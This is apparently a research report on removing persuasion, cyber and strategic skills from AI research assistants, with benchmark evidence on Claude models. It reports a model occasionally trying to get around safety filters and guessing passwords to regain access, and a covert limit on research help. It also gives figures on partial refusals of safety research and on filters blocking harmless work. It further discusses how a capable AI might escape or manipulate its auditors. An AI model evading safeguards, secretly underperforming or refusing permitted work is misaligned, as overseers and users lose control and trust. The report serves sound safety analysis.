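# How much alignment research agendas depend on persuasion, cyber and strategic skill

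## The three skills, and three ways research can depend on them

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to check that they do. Checking is manageable while a system is weaker than its overseers, because someone can read a transcript, spot the bad step and change the training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes much of the difficulty to systems that are smarter than their overseers. Such a system can act in ways its overseers can't follow, and then nobody has the right answers needed to correct it.

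The field divides into research agendas, each with its own questions and methods. Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as never leaving a permitted set of states. Those in mechanistic interpretability use the numbers inside a neural network to work out what computation it performs. Other groups run training experiments, changing how a model learns and measuring the effect on its behaviour. Researchers in scalable oversight, a closely related agenda, look for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In debate, for instance, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. Conceptual theorists ask what an agent or a goal is. Governance researchers study laws, treaties and company rules. Threat modellers work out how an AI system could cause harm, and red teamers attack the system to see whether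 it would.

AI companies plan to hand much of this work to AI. According to the critical essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, all their alignment plans depend on this. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), also sceptical, describes a plan to build an AI that is at least an expert in AI research, then use it to do research and solve alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a careful version in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Human researchers are slow and few, so if AI labour speeds up the building of stronger systems while safety work waits on people, safety falls behind. Carlsmith therefore aims for a milestone short of the full solution, an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so the milestone can't be harder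 than the final goal, and he thinks it is much easier. He would start with experiments and proofs, because people know how to check those, and use the results to help automate the conceptual work, which is checked mainly by other people thinking about it.

Call an AI system that does part or all of a researcher's work, from running experiments to proposing ideas, a research assistant.

### The dilemma behind removal

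What an AI must know to be a very good alignment research assistant overlaps with what it would need to know to escape. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, who lists the fields involved: AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security, and detailed thought about how AI systems fail. Yudkowsky says, "There's just so many dangerous domains you've got to operate in." For example, designing a test for lying requires understanding how lies work on people, and designing a secure container for an AI requires understanding how containers break.

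A weak assistant is safe but not much use. A strong one could do the research, but could also break out of its computers or persuade its overseers to let it out. The overseers can't just trust it not to escape, because making AI trustworthy is the problem they wanted it to solve.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control away from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. He finds some hope in this, because it means that for some time before any loss of control, somebody probably had an AI that could have done the research. The dilemma needs the converse, that any AI able to do the research could also take control. That doesn't follow from the first claim, just as the fact that surgeons can poison people doesn't mean that poisoners can operate. Removal is a bet that the converse is false, or that developers can make it false by taking out the particular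 skills that make a good researcher dangerous.

One alternative to removing these skills is to trust the assistant with them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the more hopeful view that ordinary training may already produce systems that keep following instructions even when they have far more freedom to act than they had in training. If that is right, developers could use an assistant with all its skills intact. Another alternative is to assume that the assistant is hostile and guard it closely enough to get useful work out of it anyway. Removing the skills depends less on good motives than the first approach and less on good safeguards than the second, because an assistant that can't hack, manipulate or outplan anyone is a smaller problem even if its motives are bad and the safeguards fail.

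The idea that these abilities are separable is not new. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world, and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter containing the list, explains how an AI could use each one. Social manipulation and hacking could both help it escape human control, while strategizing could help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. Technology research is a separate entry, as are economic productivity and the ability to improve one's own intelligence. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together, whereas removal concerns much more ordinary levels of skill. An AI might have any of these abilities without the others, and removal depends on this being possible.

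But the same guide warns that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to develop others, and that strong AI research skills might let it build social skills for itself. So a developer who removes persuasion but keeps AI research may leave the AI able to restore what was removed. Yudkowsky goes further in another passage that Carlsmith quotes, judging that even a very smart AI that worked only on biology, with the aim of making human researchers smarter, would probably be deadly. If he is right, no choice of skills to remove would make the plan safe at very high levels of ability. The case for removal therefore applies to assistants around the level of human experts or moderately above it.

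### Persuasion, cyber skill and strategy

Persuasion skill is the ability to change what people believe or do, by sound or unsound means. Examples include writing a brief that gets a minister to fund a testing laboratory and talking an engineer into revealing a password. The definition deliberately includes honest argument because both tasks require understanding what an audience already believes and what it will object to. A developer who tries to remove only a model's skill at dishonest persuasion will probably damage its skill at honest persuasion too.

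Cyber skill covers two abilities, finding weaknesses in computer systems and exploiting them. Suppose a program opens image files without checking how long each file's header is. Noticing the missing check is finding a flaw. Exploiting it means building an image file that uses the missing check to make the program run an attacker's commands, which is a separate and often harder piece of engineering. People often have one ability without the other. A code reviewer may report the flaw without knowing how to build the file, and a criminal may use a file that someone else built. A developer could in principle train an assistant that can find flaws but not exploit them.

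Strategic skill is the ability to plan against or around other agents who respond. Say a company can inspect only one in ten of an AI agent's actions, and the agent can learn from which of its actions drew a reprimand. If the inspector checks every tenth action, the agent can soon learn to behave well on those and misbehave on the rest. The inspector needs a pattern that still works after the agent has adapted to it, and finding one requires thinking through how the agent would respond to each candidate.

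Planning a research project, even an enormous one, is different from strategic skill. A scientist who schedules a year of training runs has to choose model sizes, reserve a control group and decide which result would justify the next expense, but no opponent is trying to anticipate those choices. Removing strategic skill should therefore leave this sort of planning intact. The distinction blurs in one case, which matters a good deal for alignment. If the model being studied can recognise a test and behave differently during it, the experimenter has to plan against an opponent.

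Developers can withhold a skill from a model at several stages. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether they act on the training data, the model's weights, or the system around the finished model. Developers can filter the data by deleting texts that teach the skill before training, which works only if the filter catches nearly all of them. They can also keep the texts but leave out practice on the skill, as Anthropic did with cyber tasks for some of its Claude models. After training, they can use unlearning, which adjusts the weights to erase the influence of one set of examples (the "forget set") while preserving that of another (the "retain set"). Once the model is in use, separate classifiers can read requests and answers and block those that call on the skill. The model still has the blocked skill, so *Position* calls this suppression and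 reserves "removal" for cases where nobody can draw the skill out again. The paper notes that unlearning is meant to achieve removal but often leaves traces from which the skill can re-emerge.

In this report, an assistant is "restricted" if its developers have removed its persuasion, cyber and strategic skills, never trained them in, or blocked their use. We call the whole policy "removal", although it doesn't guarantee that the skills are gone. Siddiqui and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard to guarantee. First, much knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses, so deleting the harmful part damages the rest. Their example is virology, which vaccine developers need but which could also help someone make a pathogen. Second, a model may reassemble a deleted skill from harmless pieces that it kept. Testing can't provide a guarantee either, because a model may still have a skill that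 doesn't show up on a test.

Carlsmith accepts that alignment research touches more dangerous topics than most science does, and counts this in favour of plans that automate narrower sciences instead, but he doesn't think it decisive. Developers train frontier models on internet text, which is full of psychology, game theory and computer security, so an assistant with no exposure to these subjects would need a very different kind of training. And if every frontier model has already been trained on them, the extra risk from using one on alignment seems to him worth taking. This is a fair objection to keeping an assistant ignorant of these subjects. It is a weaker objection to letting an assistant read about them without practising them, because reading about a skill is often not enough to acquire it.

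### The ancestor: AI without models of humans

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, is the closest thing to an early statement of the removal idea. Kumar and Garrabrant urged the field to put more effort into AI designs that contain no "human models", meaning any learned model of what people prefer or approve of, or of how people think and behave. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the stand-in procedures that a human model captures, such as whether a person with limited time approves of an outcome.

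Their main argument is about audits. In their example, engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They test it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then on data from stranger invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should build the system depends on whether the AI has a human model. If it has none, a design that looks good to people probably looks good because it is good. If it has one, the design may be partly a good transit system and partly something tailored to win approval, and the engineers have only their own approval to judge it by.

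Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the auditors". The auditors see L and want to know the probability of G:

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [ P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the designs the AI might produce are good, and nine in ten of the good ones look good. If only one in ten bad designs looks good, then a good-looking design is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the audit is worth holding. If the AI knows what auditors like, so that eight in ten bad designs look good, the probability drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. The auditors started at 0.5, so they have learned almost nothing from the audit, even though they feel just as reassured as before.

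Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for an exam by working through past papers, where a higher mark is weaker evidence of knowledge of the subject. They also concede that leaving out human models doesn't eliminate the problem. When an audit catches a bad design, the engineers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose faults the audit misses. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises for approval at every step.

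Kumar and Garrabrant argue that any real system will differ somewhat from its intended design, and that a small difference could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses the model to manipulate them. Knowing how people think also helps a system hide its activity and break into supposedly secure computers, because it can predict which mistakes the defenders will make. Modeling people also makes the worst accidents worse. A sign error in a system that solves abstract puzzles makes it bad at puzzles, but the same error in a system that represents human preferences could make it work against them. A lesser worry is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own aims inside the larger system. They think modeling people raises the second of these risks only slightly.

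Kumar and Garrabrant thought several kinds of research could do without human models: work on agents that people can safely interrupt, measures of an AI's side effects, systems with a clear formal specification, some designs that only answer questions, and containment. They contrasted these with debate, value learning and several related schemes, which usually have a human built into the set-up, though some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead. Theoretical work without human models already existed in 2019, but they saw a lack of engineering proposals that somebody could try.

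Kumar and Garrabrant were asking what the finished AI has to contain. For a restricted assistant, the question is what the researcher has to know, which can be very different, so this list shouldn't be read as a list of what such an assistant could work on. Containment, for example, is on the list because an AI in a sealed box needs no model of people, but whoever designs the box needs to think hard about whether the person guarding it could be talked into opening it.

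They acknowledge four difficulties. It is unclear how anyone would put such a system to good use, since a superhuman theorem prover doesn't by itself make the future go well. Tasks that look independent of people still contain information about them, because a transit system is designed for passengers and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Turning a vague wish into a precise task seems to require a model of what the person meant. Modelling people may also be the best way to reach high performance at some kinds of thinking. They conclude that the choice is close to all or nothing, and that developers should decide early whether to build very good human models or avoid them entirely. Removal as now proposed is the kind of compromise they warn against, because a restricted assistant keeps a fair amount of knowledge about people but loses some of its skill in using it.

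Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, discussed this argument with Garrabrant in a recorded conversation in 2021. Shah's main objection was that leaving out human models also means leaving out human oversight. When people supervise a system's reasoning and reward the reasoning they approve of, the system learns about people in order to satisfy them, whatever its task. Such oversight could make an AI much safer, so Garrabrant's plan gives up one protection to gain another. Shah initially thought that how much a system knows about people depends almost entirely on its task, so that a physics system would know little and a marketing system would know a lot. He granted, when Garrabrant pressed him, that supervising the reasoning also adds information about people. He guessed that it might multiply the total by ten for a physics system, a number he admitted to making up, but add perhaps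 one per cent for a marketing system.

Garrabrant's reasons had shifted since 2019, and he now put most weight on what an overseer can detect. He thought that, with enough work, people might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people in order to help them from one that models them in order to manipulate them. That gives a developer a reason to rule out thinking about humans at all. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and rated the supervised route many times more likely to succeed, though he agreed that a science-only system would be less risky at moderately superhuman levels. He feared the science-only system more far above those levels, because a system with its own goals would have reason to study the people around it and could learn fast.

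Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had described such a system in 2020 under the name "STEM AI". The model would train only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, with tools to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. He also pointed out that STEM AI can't do alignment work, because its safety depends on never reasoning about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires reasoning about them. It might even make matters worse by speeding up technology without advancing alignment.

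Alignment research varies in how much it requires thinking about people. A researcher can prove that a piece of code never writes outside its allotted memory, which is a result alignment can use, without having to think about people at all. Someone negotiating a treaty on testing standards thinks mostly about people.

### Tool, subject and delivery

No published study measures how much each agenda depends on persuasion, cyber and strategic skill. This is hard to measure partly because "depends" can mean several things, which need different remedies.

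An agenda has a tool dependence on a skill when somebody must use the skill to do the task, such as cyber skill to find an exploit. It has a subject dependence when the research studies the skill, so the researcher has to understand it but not necessarily use it. For example, a historian can study propaganda without producing any. It has a delivery dependence when the finding exists but getting people to understand, accept or act on it takes skill.

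All three skills turn up even in a small project, such as a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users. The researchers write two hundred questions with known answers, and a second version of each in which the user first proudly states a wrong answer. They run both versions and count how often the chatbot gives up the correct answer to agree with the user. Most of the work is writing code, doing the four hundred runs and comparing two percentages, and a restricted assistant could do nearly all of the work.

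Then a colleague objects that real users argue back. The researchers now want simulated users who press a wrong opinion over ten turns, as a charming and stubborn person would. Writing those users well takes persuasion skill, so the study has a tool dependence. Some of the chatbot's answers have also become vague without being quite false. "That's an interesting way to look at it" might be courtesy or flattery, and the grader can tell which only by understanding what people like to hear and why. This is a subject dependence, because the grader has to understand flattery but doesn't have to flatter anyone. Finally, suppose that the chatbot does flatter, that users enjoy it, and that fixing it would make the product less popular. The team that owns the product then has an incentive to find fault with the study. The study has a delivery dependence, because someone has to persuade that team to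 accept it and act on it.

This study doesn't involve cyber skill. It involves strategic skill only if the chatbot can tell a test from a real conversation and flatters less during tests, in which case the researchers have to plan around that behavior.

How the developer withheld the skill determines which of these jobs a restricted assistant would fail at. A filter on its answers would probably block the pushy simulated users but not affect the grading. Filtering its training data could spoil the grading too, since an assistant that has seen very little flattery may not recognize it. The meeting with the product team needs as much persuasion skill as anything else in the project, but a human researcher can attend that one meeting. The researchers would miss the assistant's help most in grading four thousand turns of simulated argument.

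## What happened when developers withheld cyber skill

Anthropic has tried to hold back the cyber skill of three of its Claude models and has published their test scores. These were product releases, not experiments, so the scores leave many questions unanswered, but they are the closest thing to a real test of removing cyber skill.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than its other abilities. The announcement gave no method and no estimate of the effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber ability to be about the same as that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 had very little exploitation skill to lose. In Anthropic's tests, it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript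 engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2 per cent of attempts on a similar test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6, so the effort may have cancelled a gain in cyber ability, or it may have had no effect.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with the next two models. It "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8, according to the July 2026 announcement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic left out only practice at cyber tasks, so both models still learned about computer security from internet text.

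The natural comparison is with Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic first offered only to selected partners. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safety filters added.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has the most complete set of scores. Anthropic switched the filters off for all the tests in this table.

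| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, average steps reached out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

OSS-Fuzz is named after a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Anthropic picked about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects where some input is known to cause a crash. The model gets the entry point but no hint about the flaw, and has to find one and then get as far as it can towards exploiting it. A memory crash scores 0.2, and writing data where the program shouldn't allow it scores 0.4. Higher scores require more control over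 where the data goes and what it contains, up to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. Opus 5 found something on almost exactly as many targets as Mythos 5, but got the top score on only 4, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Those numbers are small, and if the two models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would still happen about one time in twenty.

The Firefox test gives firmer evidence of a gap. The model gets five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, and must build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets half marks for gaining control of one of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values in use. Opus 5 got at least half marks 218 times and Mythos 5 did so 225 times. Mythos 5 went on to build a working exploit in 98 per cent of those cases, and Opus 5 in 60 per cent. Because the test supplies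 the flaws, the partial scores measure the early steps of exploitation. Anthropic reads their similarity as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, but that claim rests mostly on OSS-Fuzz.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws, since fixed, in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still has it, the patch that fixed it, and 300 turns to attack. Automatic checks record how many of 16 steps the model reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. They also replay each exploit with the memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by hard-coding a memory address that worked once. Opus 5 is only slightly behind on this test, though it completed about a quarter fewer exploits.

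The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once inside. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks where the model starts with some access and has to reach a set goal, using up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. On a corporate network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts, which the Institute rated comparable to Mythos 5. No model has completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, though its average was lower than that of Mythos 5. Opus 5 also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview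 had completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results can be consistent with each other. The Institute builds its ranges around weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and an attacker can get far into such a network using known techniques. Turning a memory bug in a modern browser into an exploit is much harder. If that explains the difference, Opus 5 lacks only a fairly narrow, advanced skill. That wouldn't reassure a developer who wants an assistant that can't break out of the company's network, because the company probably has old software and reused passwords too. However, the ranges had no defenders who reacted to an attack.

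### Whether research skill survived

Anthropic rates the two models as comparable at AI research. On its index of general ability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither model leads on every individual research task. Opus 5 made one low-level program run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was clearly better at speeding up training code that was already optimised (14.2 times against 8.4), but worse at writing a compiler and at forecasting.

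At least one model roughly matches Mythos 5 on these research tasks but is clearly worse at finishing exploits. This is the most useful fact in the card for the removal proposal, because it holds whatever caused the gap in exploitation.

These tasks can't show much about research judgement, though. Each has a clear test of success, and on all but two of the tasks in the suite, Opus 5 is already past the level Anthropic set for top human performance. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily before release and found that it wasn't close to replacing senior researchers. They also report that AI help speeds up engineering more than it improves judgement.

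An early version of Opus 5 did badly in one small trial. Anthropic asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt, after dropping the requirement that they not bind to the related protein, and none on its second. It got stuck checking its own work both times.

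This suggests another explanation for the exploit gap, because building an exploit is also a long job with many dead ends. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, points out that on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, Opus 5 stays close to Mythos 5 when both have two hours but falls behind when they have six. A model that loses its way on long jobs would produce this pattern even if it had been trained on cyber tasks all along. The Institute's ranges count against this explanation, since they are long jobs too and Opus 5 mostly kept up on them, but the published scores aren't enough to settle the question.

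### Why this is not an experiment

To measure the effect of leaving out cyber tasks, a developer would train two versions of a model whose training differs only in those tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in many other ways, most of them secret. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the size, architecture and training methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed, and *Behold Mythos!* does the same for Mythos 5, so outsiders can't tell how much cyber practice Mythos 5 had. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* puts the price of Opus 5 at half that of Fable 5, which may mean that Opus 5 is a smaller model, and a smaller model might be worse at the hardest engineering whatever its training.

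The first two columns of the table show a larger difficulty. Anthropic trained both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without cyber tasks and released them only two months apart, but working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and complete exploits on ExploitBench from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the increase to the model becoming more capable in general. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model that Anthropic similarly describes as not optimised for cyber work, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Among models without cyber training, then, general ability makes a larger difference than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

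General ability had also brought Opus 5 close to a level of cyber skill that worried Anthropic only three months earlier. In April the company kept Mythos Preview from general release while it tested safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps on ExploitBench, slightly fewer than Opus 5 did in July, but it produced working Firefox exploits in 70.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 52.4 per cent for Opus 5. If omission delayed Opus 5's cyber skill at all, the delay seems to have been some months. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every cyber test. But a restricted assistant has to be too weak to beat the defences around it, and being weaker than the newest model doesn't guarantee that.

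Omission also falls short of removal as Siddiqui and colleagues define it, because they reserve the word for cases where nobody can recover the skill. One could test this directly by training Opus 5 on a modest set of exploit exercises and measuring how quickly it catches up with Mythos 5. If a few days of training closed the gap, that would mean Opus 5 nearly had the skill already, and anyone able to retrain the model could obtain it.

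### Blocking cyber skill in use

Besides withholding cyber skill, Anthropic uses a two-stage filter on Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which decides whether to block them.

Filters of this kind lower usable cyber skill far more than omission seems to have done. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known software flaws from rough descriptions. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 per cent of them without filters and 1.0 per cent with filters. On the Firefox test, the filters cut its score to zero. The filters are hard to get around. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 100 hours attacking those on Opus 5 and completed a single task from the test set, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work elsewhere. Two other firms completed none.

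But blocking leaves the skill in place, and the model may sometimes have a reason to use it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to get into a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, always to finish the user's task. In one case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

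Filters also stop harmless work. FrontierBench is not a security test, and its 74 tasks include computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic's filters still flagged 42 per cent of Fable 5's calls on this benchmark, spread over 26 per cent of the model's attempts. They flagged 5 per cent of Opus 5's calls, in 4 per cent of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the same tasks without triggering its own filters.

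When the filters flag a call, it goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, which probably lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5 scored 33.7 per cent, against 44.4 for Opus 5 and 18.7 for Opus 4.8. If the interrupted attempts were of ordinary difficulty and scored what Opus 4.8 usually scores, Fable 5 scored about 39 per cent on the rest, and the filters lowered its overall score by about 5 points. If every interrupted attempt failed completely, they lowered it by about 12, enough to explain its whole gap with Opus 5. These are rough guesses, since the interrupted tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

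Most of the improvement from 42 to 5 per cent probably comes from Anthropic changing what it forbids. Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, which programmers routinely do to fix their own work. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits. Anthropic reports that the narrower filter catches nearly as many harmful requests as the old one. This is encouraging for removal, because it means that a better restriction can prevent fairly little useful work even where a badly drawn one prevented a lot. It also fits the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them, since Anthropic allowed part of the first again and kept blocking the second.

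Security professionals can apply for an exemption, though thezvi was somewhat surprised that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently dealt with a break-in without one.

The interruptions are rarer in everyday use. At launch, Anthropic estimated that they would affect fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, according to CSO. But ordinary use is a poor guide to technical research. In the same article, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how Fable 5 sent his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8. In one anecdote about alignment research itself, David Manheim complained in June 2026 that filters were flagging queries on alignment theory and formal verification, two subjects that involve very little hacking. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often such queries are flagged.

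Some of the friction comes from the model, not the filters. The UK AI Security Institute asked several Claude models to help with AI safety research, with no filters running. Opus 5 never refused outright but partly refused in 11.1 per cent of cases, compared with 7.2 per cent for Mythos 5 and 18.1 per cent for Opus 4.7. This is the most direct measurement available of how often a Claude model holds back on safety research. The rate of partial refusals doesn't follow the cyber training in any obvious way, since Opus 4.8, which was also trained without cyber tasks, had a rate of 9.4 per cent.

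Anthropic has also limited research skill itself. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from the Fable 5 system card about limiting the model's effectiveness on requests for frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models. Users wouldn't see the limit. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon apologised in a statement that Willison reproduces, and it now hands such requests to Opus 4.8 visibly. A hidden limit is worse for research than a refusal, because when an experiment fails, the researcher needs to know whether the idea was bad or the model's help was deliberately weakened.

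### Persuasion and strategy

There is much less evidence on persuasion and strategic skill, and most of it covers how skilled models are rather than what happens when someone withholds those skills.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is the closest equivalent for persuasion. The model has several weeks of simulated time on simulated social media platforms to run a campaign that either discourages one candidate's voters or inflames divisions in a population. It must obtain phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts, cope with bans, read replies to its posts and sometimes change course when its operator changes the goal. Anthropic used versions of the models with reduced safety training because the finished models refuse the task. Out of 32 points, Opus 5 scored 23.5 on the voter campaign and 26.0 on the division campaign, while Mythos 5 scored 24.0 and 23.5.

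The campaign test shows no gap like the clear one on Firefox exploits. That would be expected if Anthropic withheld only cyber practice, but eight runs per campaign could easily miss a modest difference. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 would still need a person to direct many steps of a real operation. The test measures how well a model runs a campaign, but it involves no people, so it can't show whether anyone would change their mind.

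In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured whether the people changed their minds. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Both mattered more than the model's size or tailoring the argument to the person. The methods worked largely by getting models to use more information, and the more persuasive a method made the models, the less accurate their claims became.

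A developer can skip training for persuasion, just as Anthropic skipped cyber tasks, and so avoid the largest boost to it. But anyone can still instruct a model to be persuasive. The model would also still be able to find relevant facts quickly and arrange them into a case, which a research assistant needs to do to write a literature review. Removing that ability would remove research skill too.

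There are only hints about strategic skill. The omission Anthropic describes for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 covers cyber tasks. CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks built by the security company Irregular, calls for some strategy as well as cyber skill, because it includes responsive monitoring by defenders and simulated employees who may or may not be careful. Opus 5 solved 33.7 per cent of it and Mythos 5 solved 47.0 per cent, but nobody can say how much of that difference is due to strategy.

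The UK AI Security Institute tested a more central part of the skill, whether a model can tell when it is being tested. When shown a real session next to an imitation and asked to tell them apart, Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time, Mythos 5 88 per cent and Opus 4.7 72 per cent. Opus 5 scored highest, although it is the weaker of the two newest models at writing exploits.

Strategic skill may also be harder to leave out of training than cyber skill. Exploit exercises are easy to recognise, so a developer can leave them out. But a model practises anticipating other agents in negotiations, games, code review and even tutoring, where it has to guess what the student will misunderstand next. To withhold strategic skill, a developer would have to decide how many of these tasks to give up.

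## Formal verification and mathematical proof

Proving a theorem takes no persuasion, cyber or strategic skill. A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it convinces people, and the mathematician has no computer to break into and no opponent to outguess. Restricting these skills would probably slow this work less than any other part of alignment research. But the skills are needed when the theorem is about something that people attack, such as a secure computer, and when somebody has to decide whether the theorem establishes what they wanted to know.

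In formal verification, researchers write each proof in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. For example, an engineer might want to verify that no file can crash a program that unpacks compressed files. She first writes this property as a formal specification, such as "for every string of bytes shorter than 64 megabytes, the program reaches its normal exit". She also needs a model, a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it, because a proof can only be about mathematical objects. Then she or an AI searches for a proof, and a program called a proof checker tests it. Last, somebody has to judge whether the specification matches what she meant, because a program that unpacks every file into garbage and then exits normally would also satisfy it.

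Writing a formal model takes care but often requires no persuasion, cyber or strategic skill. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about part of a blockchain. The proof at first covered only a model of the code, but the company later proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. Even a correct model can be hard to prove things about. As *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out, a proof about a list may be easy when it works from one end and difficult from the other, so whoever writes the model has to plan for the prover's limits.

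### What a proof checker settles

Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version of Lean, now a widely used proof checker, at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean accepts a proof only if every step applies one of a fixed set of rules. The author's reputation and the quality of the prose make no difference, so a restricted assistant that lacks persuasion skill is at no disadvantage here.

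In the first section's audit example, eight in ten bad designs could look good. Suppose instead that a checker passes only one invalid proof in ten thousand, which is also an invented number. With the other numbers unchanged, a proof that passes is valid with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.00005), or about 0.9999, however persuasive its author is. Proof checking is about the strongest way available to evaluate output itself. Carlsmith thinks that strong ways to do this are probably necessary to get top-level research from an AI that is working against its overseers.

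Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof checker Lean, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic's real formal proof is 13 million lines long. Exploiting such a bug takes cyber skill, so a restricted assistant is less likely to manage it. A second checker written by other people would probably catch most attempts.

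### Two theorems from 2026

The history of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, shows how a proof checker can help people trust a proof. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, said that the 19-page paper looked "very approachable and clear", but the proof turned out to be wrong. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts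 had gone through it.

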